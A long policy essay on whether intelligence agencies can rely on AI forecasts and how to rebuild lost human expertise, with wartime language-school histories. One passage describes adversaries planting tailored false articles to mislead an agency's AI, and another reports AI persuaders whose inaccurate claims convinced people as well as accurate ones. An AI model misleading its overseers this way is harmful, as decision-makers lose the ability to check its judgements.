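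Having a specialist check the AI's assessments becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If only ten assessments in 1,000 are wrong and the specialist flags the same proportions, the agency must hold 105 reviews to find six errors. At some point it might reasonably spend the specialist's time on something else. But a government may accept many wasted reviews to avoid one mistake that leads to war. Letting the specialist reverse assessments could even reduce the total damage, if a missed error did more than 16.5 times as much damage as a false alarm. That might be true of some warnings, but a false alarm about an attack can be dangerous too.

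### Could a second model do the checking?

An agency could save the specialist's salary by having another company's model check the first. Suppose the second model is also wrong 50 times in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will disagree with 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong assessments, far more than the specialist flagged. But if the two models share 30 errors, comparing them exposes only 20. A specialist who could spot even half of the shared errors would catch 15 that the comparison missed, despite being less accurate than either model.

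So the important question is how often different models make the same mistake. The forecasting tournaments offer only indirect evidence. In the spring comparison, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by about 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two. Adding more than ten bots made the forecasts worse. This may be because the bots share errors, since independent errors should cancel out more fully as a team grows. But it may also be because Metaculus added the bots in order of their scores, so the later ones were weaker.

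Models from different suppliers can also depend on the same sources. Metaculus tested 65 bots of its own. The 12 best used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, but all 12 got their news through the same service. If that service missed a story or carried a false one, changing the model would not help. Some differences between models still seem useful. One developer included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated less with the other models' forecasts in his bot. Some of the best forecasting systems have models from several companies debate the answer.

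People share errors as well. Israel's intelligence officers shared a mistaken view of Egypt in 1973, and most American agencies made the same mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes. A specialist who trained in the same office as the analysts, or who reads the AI's summary before the evidence, may add little independent judgment. The case for keeping specialists is strongest if they learned their subject from other material and can still consult it.

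### Planted material

Adversaries can now use AI to cheaply write false articles and social media posts tailored to mislead an agency's AI. If the agency's model relies on prediction markets, someone willing to lose money could also mislead it by pushing the price in a market with few traders. The tournaments do not test how well AI resists such attempts, because nobody has much reason to forge news reports to mislead a bot about how many cars Tesla will deliver.

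Specialists can be deceived too. Before the Iraq war, American weapons analysts believed an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. There appears to be no public case of a government deliberately misleading another's intelligence agency through the agency's AI, though neither side would be likely to announce one. For now, the objection that AI could be deceived rests on a plausible danger, and it does not establish whether a specialist would be fooled less often.

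### Questions that a forecast does not answer

A minister deciding whether to attack Iran wants to know how likely Iran is to close the Strait of Hormuz, and how an attack would change that probability. Forecasters call the second question conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether it is better than an average smart person.

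Even a good conditional forecast may mislead a minister about cause and effect. Suppose governments usually impose sanctions when a war already looks likely. The probability of war after sanctions will then be high, even if sanctions help prevent it. A minister who compared the forecasts with and without sanctions would wrongly conclude that sanctions make war more likely.

There is little evidence that AI answers conditional questions well, but specialists have not shown that they do either. The government either attacks or does not, so nobody can score what an analyst said about the choice it did not make. The institute's experts expect AI to improve gradually at these questions, and it may catch up here as it has elsewhere.

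Other parts of analysis involve no prediction. Analysts explain why a government acted, work out what a piece of equipment is for, and say when the evidence is too thin to support any conclusion. They also decide which questions to ask. Mantic's co-founder says the most advanced AI systems can already formulate their own questions about the future, but he is selling the product, and a system that can produce many questions may still miss the important ones. Still, a government that claims people are better at these tasks should be able to show it, and AI's success at forecasting gives some reason to doubt that people will stay ahead.

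### Knowledge that is in no database

Specialists never write down much of what they know, but this knowledge may matter less to a forecast than they think. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from Telling the Future, accepts that models lack the tacit knowledge people acquire by living. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, used to think this would hold models back. He now believes that human forecasters often rely on judgement because they lack time for a proper analysis, and that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

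For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travel plans. An agency might once have needed an Ethiopia specialist for the first question. The person who reported these examples works with the company and may be too impressed by its product, but they show that language alone no longer prevents AI from using obscure sources.

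These documents were public, though. An AI cannot read a remark that an official made over dinner unless someone writes it down. This is a better argument for keeping diplomats and case officers, who gather such information, than for keeping analysts, who mostly read documents. Once a diplomat has sent a cable, an AI with access can read it as well as anyone. An analyst's advantage is knowing which diplomats exaggerate, or being able to call one to ask what the cable left out. Nobody has measured how often that changes an assessment, and a government with good records of its officers' past reports could give the AI some of this knowledge.

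### When the supplier is gone

An agency that relies on a company's model also relies on the company to keep providing it. A supplier can go bankrupt, change its terms or withdraw a model. The government can also bar a supplier, as the US did in 2026 with its order against Anthropic's models. If the agency has let its specialists go by then, it must find another model quickly or work without one.

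Using several suppliers reduces this risk less than one might expect, because companies that sell forecasts often build on other companies' models, so two contracts may depend on the same laboratory. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament used OpenAI's GPT-5 and bought its research from several outside services. Torchcast, whose systems led the early ForecastBench results, combines its own models with commercially available ones.

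An agency can also lose its specialists, as the State Department's layoffs showed. If it had the right to store a model on its own computers, it could keep using the model after the supplier had gone, though the model would gradually fall behind its competitors. Specialists can't be backed up in this way. The risk of losing a supplier is therefore a reason to avoid depending on any one source of judgement, and only partly a reason to prefer people.

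A supplier can also influence judgements without withdrawing anything, by deciding which positions its model will argue for. An agency would need people who knew the subject to notice that the model kept leaving out one side of an argument.

### A persuasive machine and an uncertain checker

The flagging example assumed that the checker doesn't change their mind while reading the AI's work. But a checker may raise a doubt, ask the AI about it and accept the answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI can be in conversation. Their four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

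Participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

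AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

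A checker with little knowledge is in a similar position. Given an assessment with 37 claims, they might look up a few and trust the rest. Asking the AI to defend a doubtful judgement could make matters worse, because it would reply with more claims that the checker cannot assess. In the arithmetic above, a deskilled checker who drops half of their justified objections after such an exchange finds five errors instead of ten. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but a checker usually has to decide within hours or days.

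Knowing more about the issue gave people only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public discussing what policy Britain should have, with no duty to look for mistakes, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An analyst who checks facts for a living may be harder to convince, and an agency can instruct its AI to present doubts as well as conclusions. But the result should worry specialists who expect to win an argument because they are right. If a minister reads their dissent and then asks the AI about their objections, the AI may be more convincing than the specialists even when it is wrong.

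## Can lost expertise be rebuilt before a crisis?

Governments have taught beginners to translate a hard language in about six months, when they still had someone who could teach it. Producing a specialist whose judgement colleagues trust probably takes closer to ten years, and many crises come with less than a year's notice. A government that has lost its specialists can replace some of their skills in less than a year, mostly by bringing back people who already have them.

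### How long each stage takes

To add one more officer who can follow Arab politics in Arabic, the State Department has to recruit someone, investigate their background, teach them the language and arrange a first posting. Then it has to wait until the officer has seen enough of the region to judge it well.

The language stage has the firmest figures. US officials grade speaking and reading from 0 to 5. Someone at level 2 can manage routine conversations and a limited range of work. Level 3 allows an officer to take part in most professional discussions, and is the minimum for most generalist posts that require a language. The State Department's *Language Incentive Pay (LIP)* (2023) gives the normal length of its courses:

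| Language | Weeks to level 2 | Weeks to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16–20 | 24 |
| German | 24 | 36 |
| Russian, Persian, Urdu | 28–32 | 44 |
| Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 44 | 88 |

An older State Department list puts Persian, Dari and Urdu among the languages that require 44 weeks of training, at 25 class hours a week. The often-quoted figure of 88 weeks, or about 20 months, is therefore right for Arabic but twice the time needed for Persian.

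Some of the work requires more than level 3 proficiency. In 2016 auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed American diplomats in five countries. GAO's *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017) describes a diplomat at level 3+ who negotiated with Chinese officials all night on cybersecurity. A colleague at level 3 said he could not have got the same result. Officials in China and Korea told the auditors that only a near-native speaker could follow the tone of social media.

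The other stages are harder to time. Recruitment and a background investigation for top-secret access can together take most of a year. They often take longer for people who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives, as many good linguists have. A first posting lasts two or three years. By the end of it, an Arabic specialist would have spent roughly five years in the process, and a Persian specialist about four.

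Nobody appears to have measured how much longer it takes before a specialist's judgement deserves trust. Klein's fire commanders had learned their patterns over more than ten years, and the five senior analysts dismissed from INR averaged 15 years' experience. These people were already good, so the figures do not show how soon their judgement became reliable. The State Department also slows the process by generally discouraging consecutive tours in one country, partly for fear that officers will begin to see things from the host government's side.

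Some stages can overlap. A recruit can study Arabic while investigators check his background, since language lessons involve no secret material, though the department would then pay to teach some people it later rejects. The second 44 weeks of Arabic usually take place at schools overseas, where students also get to know a country. Officers can also finish learning on the job, and the department pays a bonus to those who arrive below the required level and reach it in the first half of their tour. Overlaps like these might save a year or so out of five. They do little to speed up the development of judgement, because analysts have to wait for events to see how their forecasts turned out.

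Training also takes people away from their desks. Personnel officials told GAO's auditors that the main reason for language gaps was the lack of a fully funded "training float", meaning spare staff who cover for colleagues in class. The department's language school was also teaching many languages in shifts because it did not have enough classrooms, an official there told The Foreign Service Journal (2005).

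### Learning Japanese during a war

Britain went to war with Japan in December 1941 with hardly anyone who could read Japanese. The School of Oriental Studies in London, now SOAS, had produced two graduates in the language in its first 23 years, according to a book review, All the Anime's *Books*. The historian of Japan Peter Kornicki recounts that SOAS had tried and failed to persuade the government to start training well before the war (*Frank Daniels' report on the wartime Japanese courses at SOAS*, 2018).

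The codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed translators at once. SOAS said that fully training linguists would take five years, but under pressure it agreed to a two-year course, according to MK Heritage. John Tiltman, a leading codebreaker, thought two years was too long. He had taught himself enough Japanese in six months to break the codes of Japan's military attachés.

Tiltman found Oswald Tuck, a 65-year-old retired naval instructor who had learned Japanese as a young officer in East Asia. They met on 22 December 1941, and Tuck's first class began in Bedford six weeks later. The class's few dictionaries and textbooks were his own. He taught 22 men and one woman the formal military Japanese they would find in decoded messages. They finished on 27 June 1942, after just under five months. Most went straight to intelligence work, but Tuck kept one of the best, Eric Ceadel, as a teacher. The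 Japan Society's *Capitan Oswald Tuck and the Bedford Japanese School 1942-1945* says that Tuck ran eleven successive courses, which trained more than 220 people.

Bedford succeeded partly because Tuck taught only what the job required. His students could translate a naval signal, but nobody expected them to explain Japanese cabinet politics. They were also exceptionally able classicists, whom Tiltman recruited from Oxford and Cambridge before any other part of the war effort had claimed them.

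Other British courses were harder on students. Stephen Mercado, who reviewed Kornicki's book *Eavesdropping on the Emperor* for the CIA's journal, says that many students could not cope with the pressure. The instructor of an 11-week course in spoken Japanese said that after the fifth week students had either been "carried away screaming" or taken to the language.

SOAS began with very few teachers. Frank Daniels, who ran its courses, had help from his Japanese wife, former missionaries, and Japanese residents whom the government released from internment. SOAS then kept some of its best students as instructors. Douglas Mills, for example, entered the translators' course as a student in January 1943 and was teaching by the end of the year.

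The US Navy had started its own school in California shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor. When the government forced Japanese Americans out of the West Coast and into camps, the school had to move inland to the University of Colorado in Boulder to keep its teachers. The City of Boulder says that 47 teachers had arrived from seven camps by the autumn of 1942. According to Discover Nikkei, some faced hostility from fellow internees for agreeing to help the government that had locked them up.

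An instructor at the US Navy's Japanese language school recalled that students had fourteen months for a textbook series that normally took three years (US Navy Japanese/Oriental Language School Archival Project). Groups that had begun in California graduated from August 1942 onwards. The first class to study entirely at Boulder finished on 1 July 1943, almost 19 months after Pearl Harbor (University of Colorado at Boulder Libraries, *The Interpreter*, 2004). By 1946 the school had trained more than 1,100 naval officers. The Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 347* gives 1,650, but this counts everyone who entered the school's language programmes, including the Chinese, Russian and Malay ones added in 1944.

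These graduates were valuable because the war was long. In its first months Britain had to rely on the few linguists it already had. Singapore fell on 15 February 1942, when Tuck's first students had been in class for 13 days. In April, when those students still had two months of training left, translators read an intercepted message in time for most of the British Eastern Fleet to escape a Japanese attack at Ceylon.

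The courses did produce regional experts, but much later. Ceadel became Cambridge's first lecturer in Japanese in 1947, and Hugh Cortazzi, another wartime linguist, eventually served as ambassador to Japan.

### Teaching Russian to conscripts

By 1951 the British armed forces thought they would need 3,784 Russian linguists in a war with the Soviet Union, excluding those for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Navy had twenty. According to the Royal Navy Research Archive, a committee of the three services began organising new schools in March 1951 and opened the first courses that October. The Joint Services School for Linguists took in 300 to 360 men three times a year and planned to train about 70% of them as translators and the rest as interpreters, a higher standard.

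The men were mostly conscripts doing National Service, so the services had first choice of a generation of clever school-leavers. Between 5,000 and 6,000 of them passed through the courses. Many translators gained an A level in Russian, the usual school-leaving qualification, and often found it easier than the services' own exam, according to the Military Intelligence Museum. But so many men dropped out of the first three intakes that the committee had to revise its target.

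Britain could staff the schools because Russian speakers had been fleeing to the West since 1917. One list of 65 teachers at Bodmin, the main school in the early years, includes 22 civilians from Russia or the Soviet Union, 15 Poles and six Latvians, but only 16 Britons. A government could not count on finding so many teachers for every language.

The scheme's weakness was that its students left. National Service lasted two years, so a man who spent much of it in class had little time left to use his Russian. Some interpreters went into work unrelated to their training. Times Higher Education's *The high fliers on edge of anarchy* (2003), a review of a history of the school, says that for many the most secret thing they learned was the Russian for the parts of an aeroplane or a rifle. They were a reserve of translators for a war that did not happen, and the supply ended with conscription.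 In Hansard (1963), an MP asks whether the forces could still find enough Russian speakers without conscription, and the defence minister answers that two smaller service schools were adequate.

The United States also invested in languages after a shock, but chose a slower method. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act eleven months later. The act paid universities to teach neglected languages and study the regions where people spoke them, and it gave students fellowships. A beginner who took a fellowship in 1959 and went on to a doctorate would probably have finished in the mid-1960s, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The act helped much more in the crisis of 2001, because some of the Urdu and Persian speakers whom the agencies then wanted had studied on the Title VI programmes that grew out of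 it. The Trump administration has been cutting those programmes.

### The search for linguists after 2001

The State Department lost more people than it hired in the 1990s, according to GAO's 2003 audit *State Department*. It began a large recruitment drive in 2002 and filled its junior officer vacancies fairly quickly, but it remained short of people who spoke hard languages. GAO later told Congress that the drive had made progress but had not fully met its goals.

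In 2006, GAO found that almost a third of the people in language posts did not meet the language requirements. In Sana'a, Yemen's capital, 60% did not. GAO's later reviews found that the overall share was still 31% in October 2008, seven years after the September 11 attacks, and had fallen to 23% by September 2016.

These percentages understate the department's gain in linguists, because it was also adding language posts. The number of posts grew from 3,599 to 4,461 in those eight years, and the number held by someone who met the requirements rose 36%, from 2,260 to 3,077. But the percentages also leave out vacant posts. In Arabic, 106 of 291 officers did not meet the requirements in 2016 and another 80 posts were vacant, so only 185 of 371 posts, or half, had a qualified person. The shortage remained after fifteen years, although a beginner can be taught Arabic in less than two.

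The department had money and a clear reason to act for much of this time, so the shortage is evidence that training capacity and incentives can matter more than the length of a course. Many officers believed that spending too long in one region would hurt their chances of promotion. Some did not want to study for up to two years for a posting that had been cut to one year. Congress could not have solved these problems just by paying for more teachers.

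In November 2004 President Bush ordered the CIA to increase its number of fully qualified analysts by half. Even if nobody leaves, an organisation that grows by half in a few years ends up with newcomers in a third of its posts. Each experienced analyst then has more people to teach, just when the government wants more from them.

Britain's Foreign Office had a smaller gap to repair when it opened its new language school in September 2013, because outside teachers had kept teaching its diplomats. But on the American timetable, a beginner who started Russian the day the school opened would have been only about 60% of the way to level 3 when Russia annexed Crimea.

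### Recovering a forgotten technique

Technical knowledge is sometimes easier to recover, since engineers can test whether they have got it right. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's submarine missiles. But the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left, according to a GAO report quoted by Fox News.

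GAO found that the agency finished the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target and spent $69 million on the production problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reports that, according to a spokesman, the agency had resolved all the issues with Fogbank by May 2009.

The newspaper thought the delay confirmed fears that the weapons laboratories were losing expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that GAO's report was about bad management. Both explanations seem partly right. According to GAO, the agency had identified the risk beforehand and drawn up a strategy, but did not carry it out properly. Competent managers might have avoided much of the delay, but the problem they had to manage arose because the knowledge had been lost.

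Keeping the old staff might not have solved everything. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, and the product came out wrong when the new plant used cleaner ingredients. Investigators found the cause by comparing old records with new results. An intelligence agency that had lost its expertise on a foreign government could also study its old files, but it would have no equivalent of a finished sample to check its judgements against.

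In 1995, after interviewing nuclear weapon designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that much of what designers know is tacit. Textbooks and computer programs help, but designers also have to judge whether a calculation can be trusted for a new design, and they had learned to do this from older colleagues and test explosions. The United States stopped those tests in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if the last designers with that experience retired without successors, a country might have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons.

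They pointed to countries that had needed years to build a bomb even with good information. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet Soviet scientists took four years to test a copy. The comparison is flawed because making the plutonium took much of that time. Anyone reinventing the bomb would also have faster computers and would know that it could be built. But the argument does apply to specialists such as the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. A government that lost them could hire good engineers quickly and still wait years for one with the same experience.

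### How slowly a corps recovers

In the workforce example, managers halved their intake of trainees, restored it in year 12, and had about 410 specialists left in year 19 instead of 600. After that, 48 people qualify every year. The corps grows by 15 in the first year, because 33 of the 410 leave. Growth then slows, since a larger corps loses more people. The gap that remains n years later is

gap = 190 × 0.92ⁿ

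Half of the gap closes in about eight years. The corps doesn't return to 498, the size that first alarmed the managers, until year 27, which is 15 years after they restored the intake. It reaches 570 in about year 41.

Shorter training brings the turning point forward, but the corps would still need about eight years from then to close half the gap.

Managers could do better by hiring more people than before the cut. If they took on 96 trainees a year from year 12, the corps would pass 600 in year 23. But it would have no additional specialists before year 20, and the existing ones would struggle to teach so many trainees. By year 19 the agency would have 672 trainees and 410 specialists, or about 16 trainees for every ten specialists, compared with fewer than six for every ten before the cut. Bedford and SOAS dealt with their shortage of teachers by having their best students teach, which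 works for grammar but much less well for judgement.

### How much warning governments get

The war with Iran began 33 weeks after the State Department sent its dismissal notices in July 2025. A beginner who started Persian training on the day of the layoffs would have reached about level 2 by the time the war began. A beginner in Arabic would have reached level 2 in speaking but only level 1 in reading. Either person could have helped a stranded family find an airport, but could not have confidently followed a negotiation or read a newspaper.

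Other crises left even less time. The shah fled Iran about five months after the CIA paper in which analysts saw no sign of revolution. Russia annexed Crimea four months after Ukraine's president refused to sign the agreement with the European Union.

A short crisis also leaves no time to train people after it starts. Tuck's students had more than three years of war left when they graduated. In the Iran war, a fragile ceasefire had taken hold by April, according to The Intercept. An 11-week course begun when the war started would not have finished by then.

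Governments sometimes get longer warnings and fail to act on them. In his account of SOAS's appeals, Kornicki cites letters from January 1939, almost three years before Japan attacked. That would have been enough time for the two-year course the school later offered. American officials in July 2025 also had some reason to expect trouble with Iran, since the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites less than three weeks earlier. Even without knowing when the next war would come, they could have seen that Persian speakers might be useful.

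Long rivalries are easier to prepare for. A government that fears a war over Taiwan in the 2030s has time to teach people Chinese and send them to the region, if it starts now and keeps paying. The greater risk is probably with countries that seem quiet. Governments cut specialists on those countries first, and with fewer specialists they are likely to take longer to notice trouble, which leaves less time to train new ones.

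### Who could fill the gap?

Former staff can help soonest because they speak the language, have the contacts and have some idea of how the office works. The dismissed Foreign Service officers who volunteered during the Iran war said they could staff several shifts of a crisis task force, and the department would not have had to wait for new background investigations.

This advantage shrinks with time as clearances lapse, contacts move to other jobs, and languages fade. When deciding on extra pay for language skills, the State Department accepts a test result for at most five years. But it assumes that anyone who once reached level 4 still has at least level 3, unless a later test shows otherwise. This pay rule does not measure how much people remember, but it suggests that the department expects advanced speakers to keep much of what they learned.

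If managers in the workforce example recalled 50 former specialists in year 12, the corps would grow at once from 498 to 548. If the recalled specialists left at the usual rate, about 28 would remain in year 19, and the low point would be 438 instead of 410. Recall therefore gives an agency some time, but the agency still needs new trainees. Former staff may be most useful as teachers, as Tuck was.

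Scholars can offer deep knowledge of a country and start work on open sources immediately. They would need clearances to examine secret evidence, however, and some would refuse to work for an intelligence agency. Hiring new graduates would save less time. The Council of American Ambassadors' *American Diplomacy and the Foreign Language Challenge* says that the average language graduate of an American university tests at level 1+ or 2. Someone hired at level 2 in Arabic would skip the first 44 weeks of language training but still need another 44.

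People who grew up speaking a language at home can often understand hints that an officer with 88 weeks of lessons would miss, but governments make limited use of them. GAO found that the State Department sometimes bars Chinese and Russian speakers from working in their families' countries if they have relatives there, because a foreign government could threaten those relatives. Egypt refuses diplomatic status to Americans who are also its citizens. Such rules matter less for translators and teachers who work domestically. For example, the Navy's school in Boulder depended on teachers whom the government had barred from living in California as security risks.

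Embassies also employ local people, who already know the country. Diplomats told GAO that they ask these colleagues to translate emails and meetings, but cannot rely on them when the subject is politically sensitive. A government most needs its own expert for those conversations.

Allies can help train a ministry's analysts or share their own assessments. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy sent five officers to learn Japanese at the American school in Colorado. An ally's analysts could also cover a country on which a small foreign ministry has no expert. But they would choose what to share, and the ministry would have few ways to check it. For example, a small ally that relied on the American assessment that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges would have repeated the mistake.

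AI translation can help on the first day of a crisis, especially with a backlog like the one of 2001. AI tutors might help people learn faster, since students could practise speaking at any hour. No published trial appears to have tested whether these tutors shorten the course to level 3 in a hard language. The Turkish school experiment gives some reason for caution, since even the tutor that gave hints did not raise test scores.

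Even if AI tutors cut the Arabic course by a quarter, it would still take 66 weeks, twice the time between the layoffs and the 2026 war. AI tutors might be more useful to a retired officer who once spoke Arabic well and has a month to refresh it.

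## What can keep independent expertise alive?

Because lost specialists take years to replace, an agency has to protect its specialists' skills while its AI is still working well. The most promising measures make specialists regularly do the work themselves. But the best evidence for these measures comes from aircraft pilots, and no agency appears to have tested them on analysts. Most proposals from intelligence professionals would make analysts more careful with AI but wouldn't teach them anything about the countries they cover.

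### Flying by hand

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the autopilot does most of the flying. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, says that data from accidents and routine flights point to declining manual skill as a possible danger. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and sometimes an entire flight. The captain decides when weather, traffic and fatigue allow it.

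The FAA does not say how much practice is enough. In an earlier safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it told airlines to avoid quotas such as ten hours a month unless they have scientific evidence for them.

There is some evidence that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles*, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and the type of route they flew predicted the results better than rank did. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A finding about mental skills is closer to what analysts do. A working group whose recommendations the FAA has published cites a NASA study that found that skills such as navigating and recognising a failure erode quickly without practice.

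Advice alone has not solved the problem in aviation. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an International Civil Aviation Organization working group still found many pilots too reliant on automation. One reason, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), is that pilots avoid flying by hand so they don't trigger alerts in the airline's monitoring system.

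An intelligence agency could set aside a day a month on which analysts work from original documents, without AI summaries, translations or drafts. This would slow the decay of their skills and maintain their knowledge of the subject, because they would be reading about it. But an analyst who expects a weak unaided paper to count against her at promotion time will find reasons to skip the day, so managers would have to keep the results out of appraisals.

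### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy let a skill lapse and then revived it. Sailors can work out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars with a sextant, but satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the method in 2000 and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. The academy resumed in 2015 on orders from the head of the Navy, because satellite signals can fail and enemies can interfere with them. The new classroom teaching lasted three hours, which would not prepare anyone to navigate across an ocean, though nearly 600 midshipmen also got some practical experience on summer cruises.

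The Navy has since gone further. According to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, the course for ships' navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. Students learn the manual methods before the electronic system. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the course, says this lets them look at the display and say "that doesn't look right". Crews making open-ocean crossings must now also practise celestial navigation, so the skill does not depend on what officers remember from school.

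An instructor credits the longer course with a 17% increase in graduation and pass rates among enlisted sailors. That is weak evidence for the manual methods, since two extra weeks of teaching would probably help students pass whatever those weeks covered. It also does not show how often graduates notice a faulty display at sea. A navigator can compare her star sighting with the satellite position and see her mistake within minutes. Analysts could get similar feedback on translations but seldom on political judgements.

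An agency could easily copy the order of teaching. A new analyst could spend some months working with original reports before getting access to AI. This addresses the failure to acquire skill, but the agency would lose whatever extra work the analyst could have done with AI in those months.

### Writing down a judgement first

Another rule would require an analyst to record her answer, her confidence in it and her main reasons before seeing the AI's answer. She could then change her mind, but would have to note why. This would give her practice in making judgements and make it harder to mistake the AI's view for her own.

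The staff officer writing in War on the Rocks similarly advises framing a problem before turning to AI. The officer warns that an agency that skips this step ends up with staff who cannot explain how they reached a conclusion. The officer argues from experience and presents no test of the rule.

The aircraft experiments with cadets and the public give some reason for caution, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice and some still changed it. No one saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first helped.

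The rule would take little time. An analyst who writes two assessments a week and spends half an hour on each initial judgement would use one hour of a 40-hour week, or 2.5%. The rule would also produce evidence that agencies lack about whether their analysts or their AI are more accurate, because both would have answered the same questions independently. However, the analyst has to start from the original evidence, because if she has read only the AI's summary, her first judgement already depends on what the AI left out.

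### Keeping work for trainees

Agencies could reserve some translating, sorting and drafting for junior staff even though a machine does it faster. The experiments on pupils and programmers support this, but they do not show how much routine work a trainee analyst needs.

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, suggests that where AI does work analysts could have done themselves, agencies can check it against a sample that people produce by hand. Ellison doesn't mention trainees, but if they produced the sample, the work would train them as well as test the AI. This would make such duplicated work easier to defend in a budget.

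Suppose one machine translation in 50 contains a serious mistake. A trainee who translates 100 of the same documents by hand and compares her versions with the machine's will come across two of the faulty translations on average. If she recognises every mistake she meets, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one. She will make more mistakes than the machine, so a senior linguist would have to settle the disagreements, and she may learn most from that discussion.

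In the workforce example, an agency hires 48 trainees a year. If they spent half their first two years on such work, it would take up the time of 48 full-time staff. The agency would be paying these people anyway, so it would lose only the other work they could have done, and for beginners that loss is probably modest.

### A small unit with the right to dissent

Even if an agency cannot protect all its specialists, it could protect a few by putting them in a separate unit. The unit would have regional, linguistic and technical experts, its own access to raw reports and the right to attach a dissent to any joint assessment. The best argument for such a unit is the dissent on Iraq by INR, the US State Department's intelligence bureau, though this is a single case and INR relied on another department's laboratories.

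INR also shows that a good reputation provides little protection. Despite its tradition of dissent, the bureau lost analysts when the State Department cut staff in 2025. Legislators could set a minimum number of specialists and a separate budget, so that a new director could not cut the unit quietly. That would address attrition and the temptation to leave posts empty, though a president could still ignore the unit.

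A unit of 30 would cost $7.5 million a year, assuming a full cost of $250,000 per person. A less obvious drawback is that the rest of the agency might lose some of its best people to the unit and leave the questioning of assessments to them. The unit's analysts would also need to work regularly without AI. If they read the same AI summaries as everyone else, they might never see a reason to use their right to dissent.

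### Reserves

A reserve keeps people available after they have left government or while they do other jobs. The US created the National Language Service Corps in 2007 because federal agencies were short of linguists. Fair Observer's *Dismantling the NLSC Threatens America's Language Readiness* (2025), an opinion article, says that the corps had more than 10,000 volunteers who together spoke over 500 languages. Under the law, as copied on Congress.wiki, the defence secretary can call on them to help any federal agency, and may charge fees up to the full cost of the service. Such a reserve therefore costs little when nobody needs it, although someone still has to test the volunteers and update the list.

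In late 2025 the corps announced on its website that it would close on 14 March 2026. The opinion article reports finding no official explanation. The closing date fell two weeks after the war with Iran began, though it is unclear whether the corps closed on schedule.

Volunteers of this kind provide language skills, but only some would know how to judge an intelligence report or have the clearance to see one. Former officials are more useful for that. The U.S. Congress' *Diplomatic Reserve Corps Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two House members introduced a month after the war began, would create a State Department reserve of 250 people in its first year, growing to 1,000. Retired staff could join, and the department would code each member's skills so that in a crisis it could quickly find, say, Persian speakers who had run an evacuation. PolicyRisk describes another bill that would allow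 a surge reserve of rehired officers with clearances and the right languages, but neither bill is law.

Ten paid training days a year for each of 1,000 reservists would equal the working time of about 45 full-time officers. Without such training, reservists would gradually lose skills such as speaking Persian. A reserve also helps only if leaders are willing to use it, and the State Department turned down its own dismissed officers in March 2026.

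### Paying universities

Reserves preserve existing expertise, while links with universities help to replace it. The US defence department runs the Boren awards, which pay for students to learn languages that matter to national security, mostly by spending an academic year abroad. In return, recipients agree to work for at least a year in a national security job. The *2025 NSEP Annual Report* (2025) from DLNSEO, the defence office that manages the programme, says that 213 of 853 applicants received awards in 2025.

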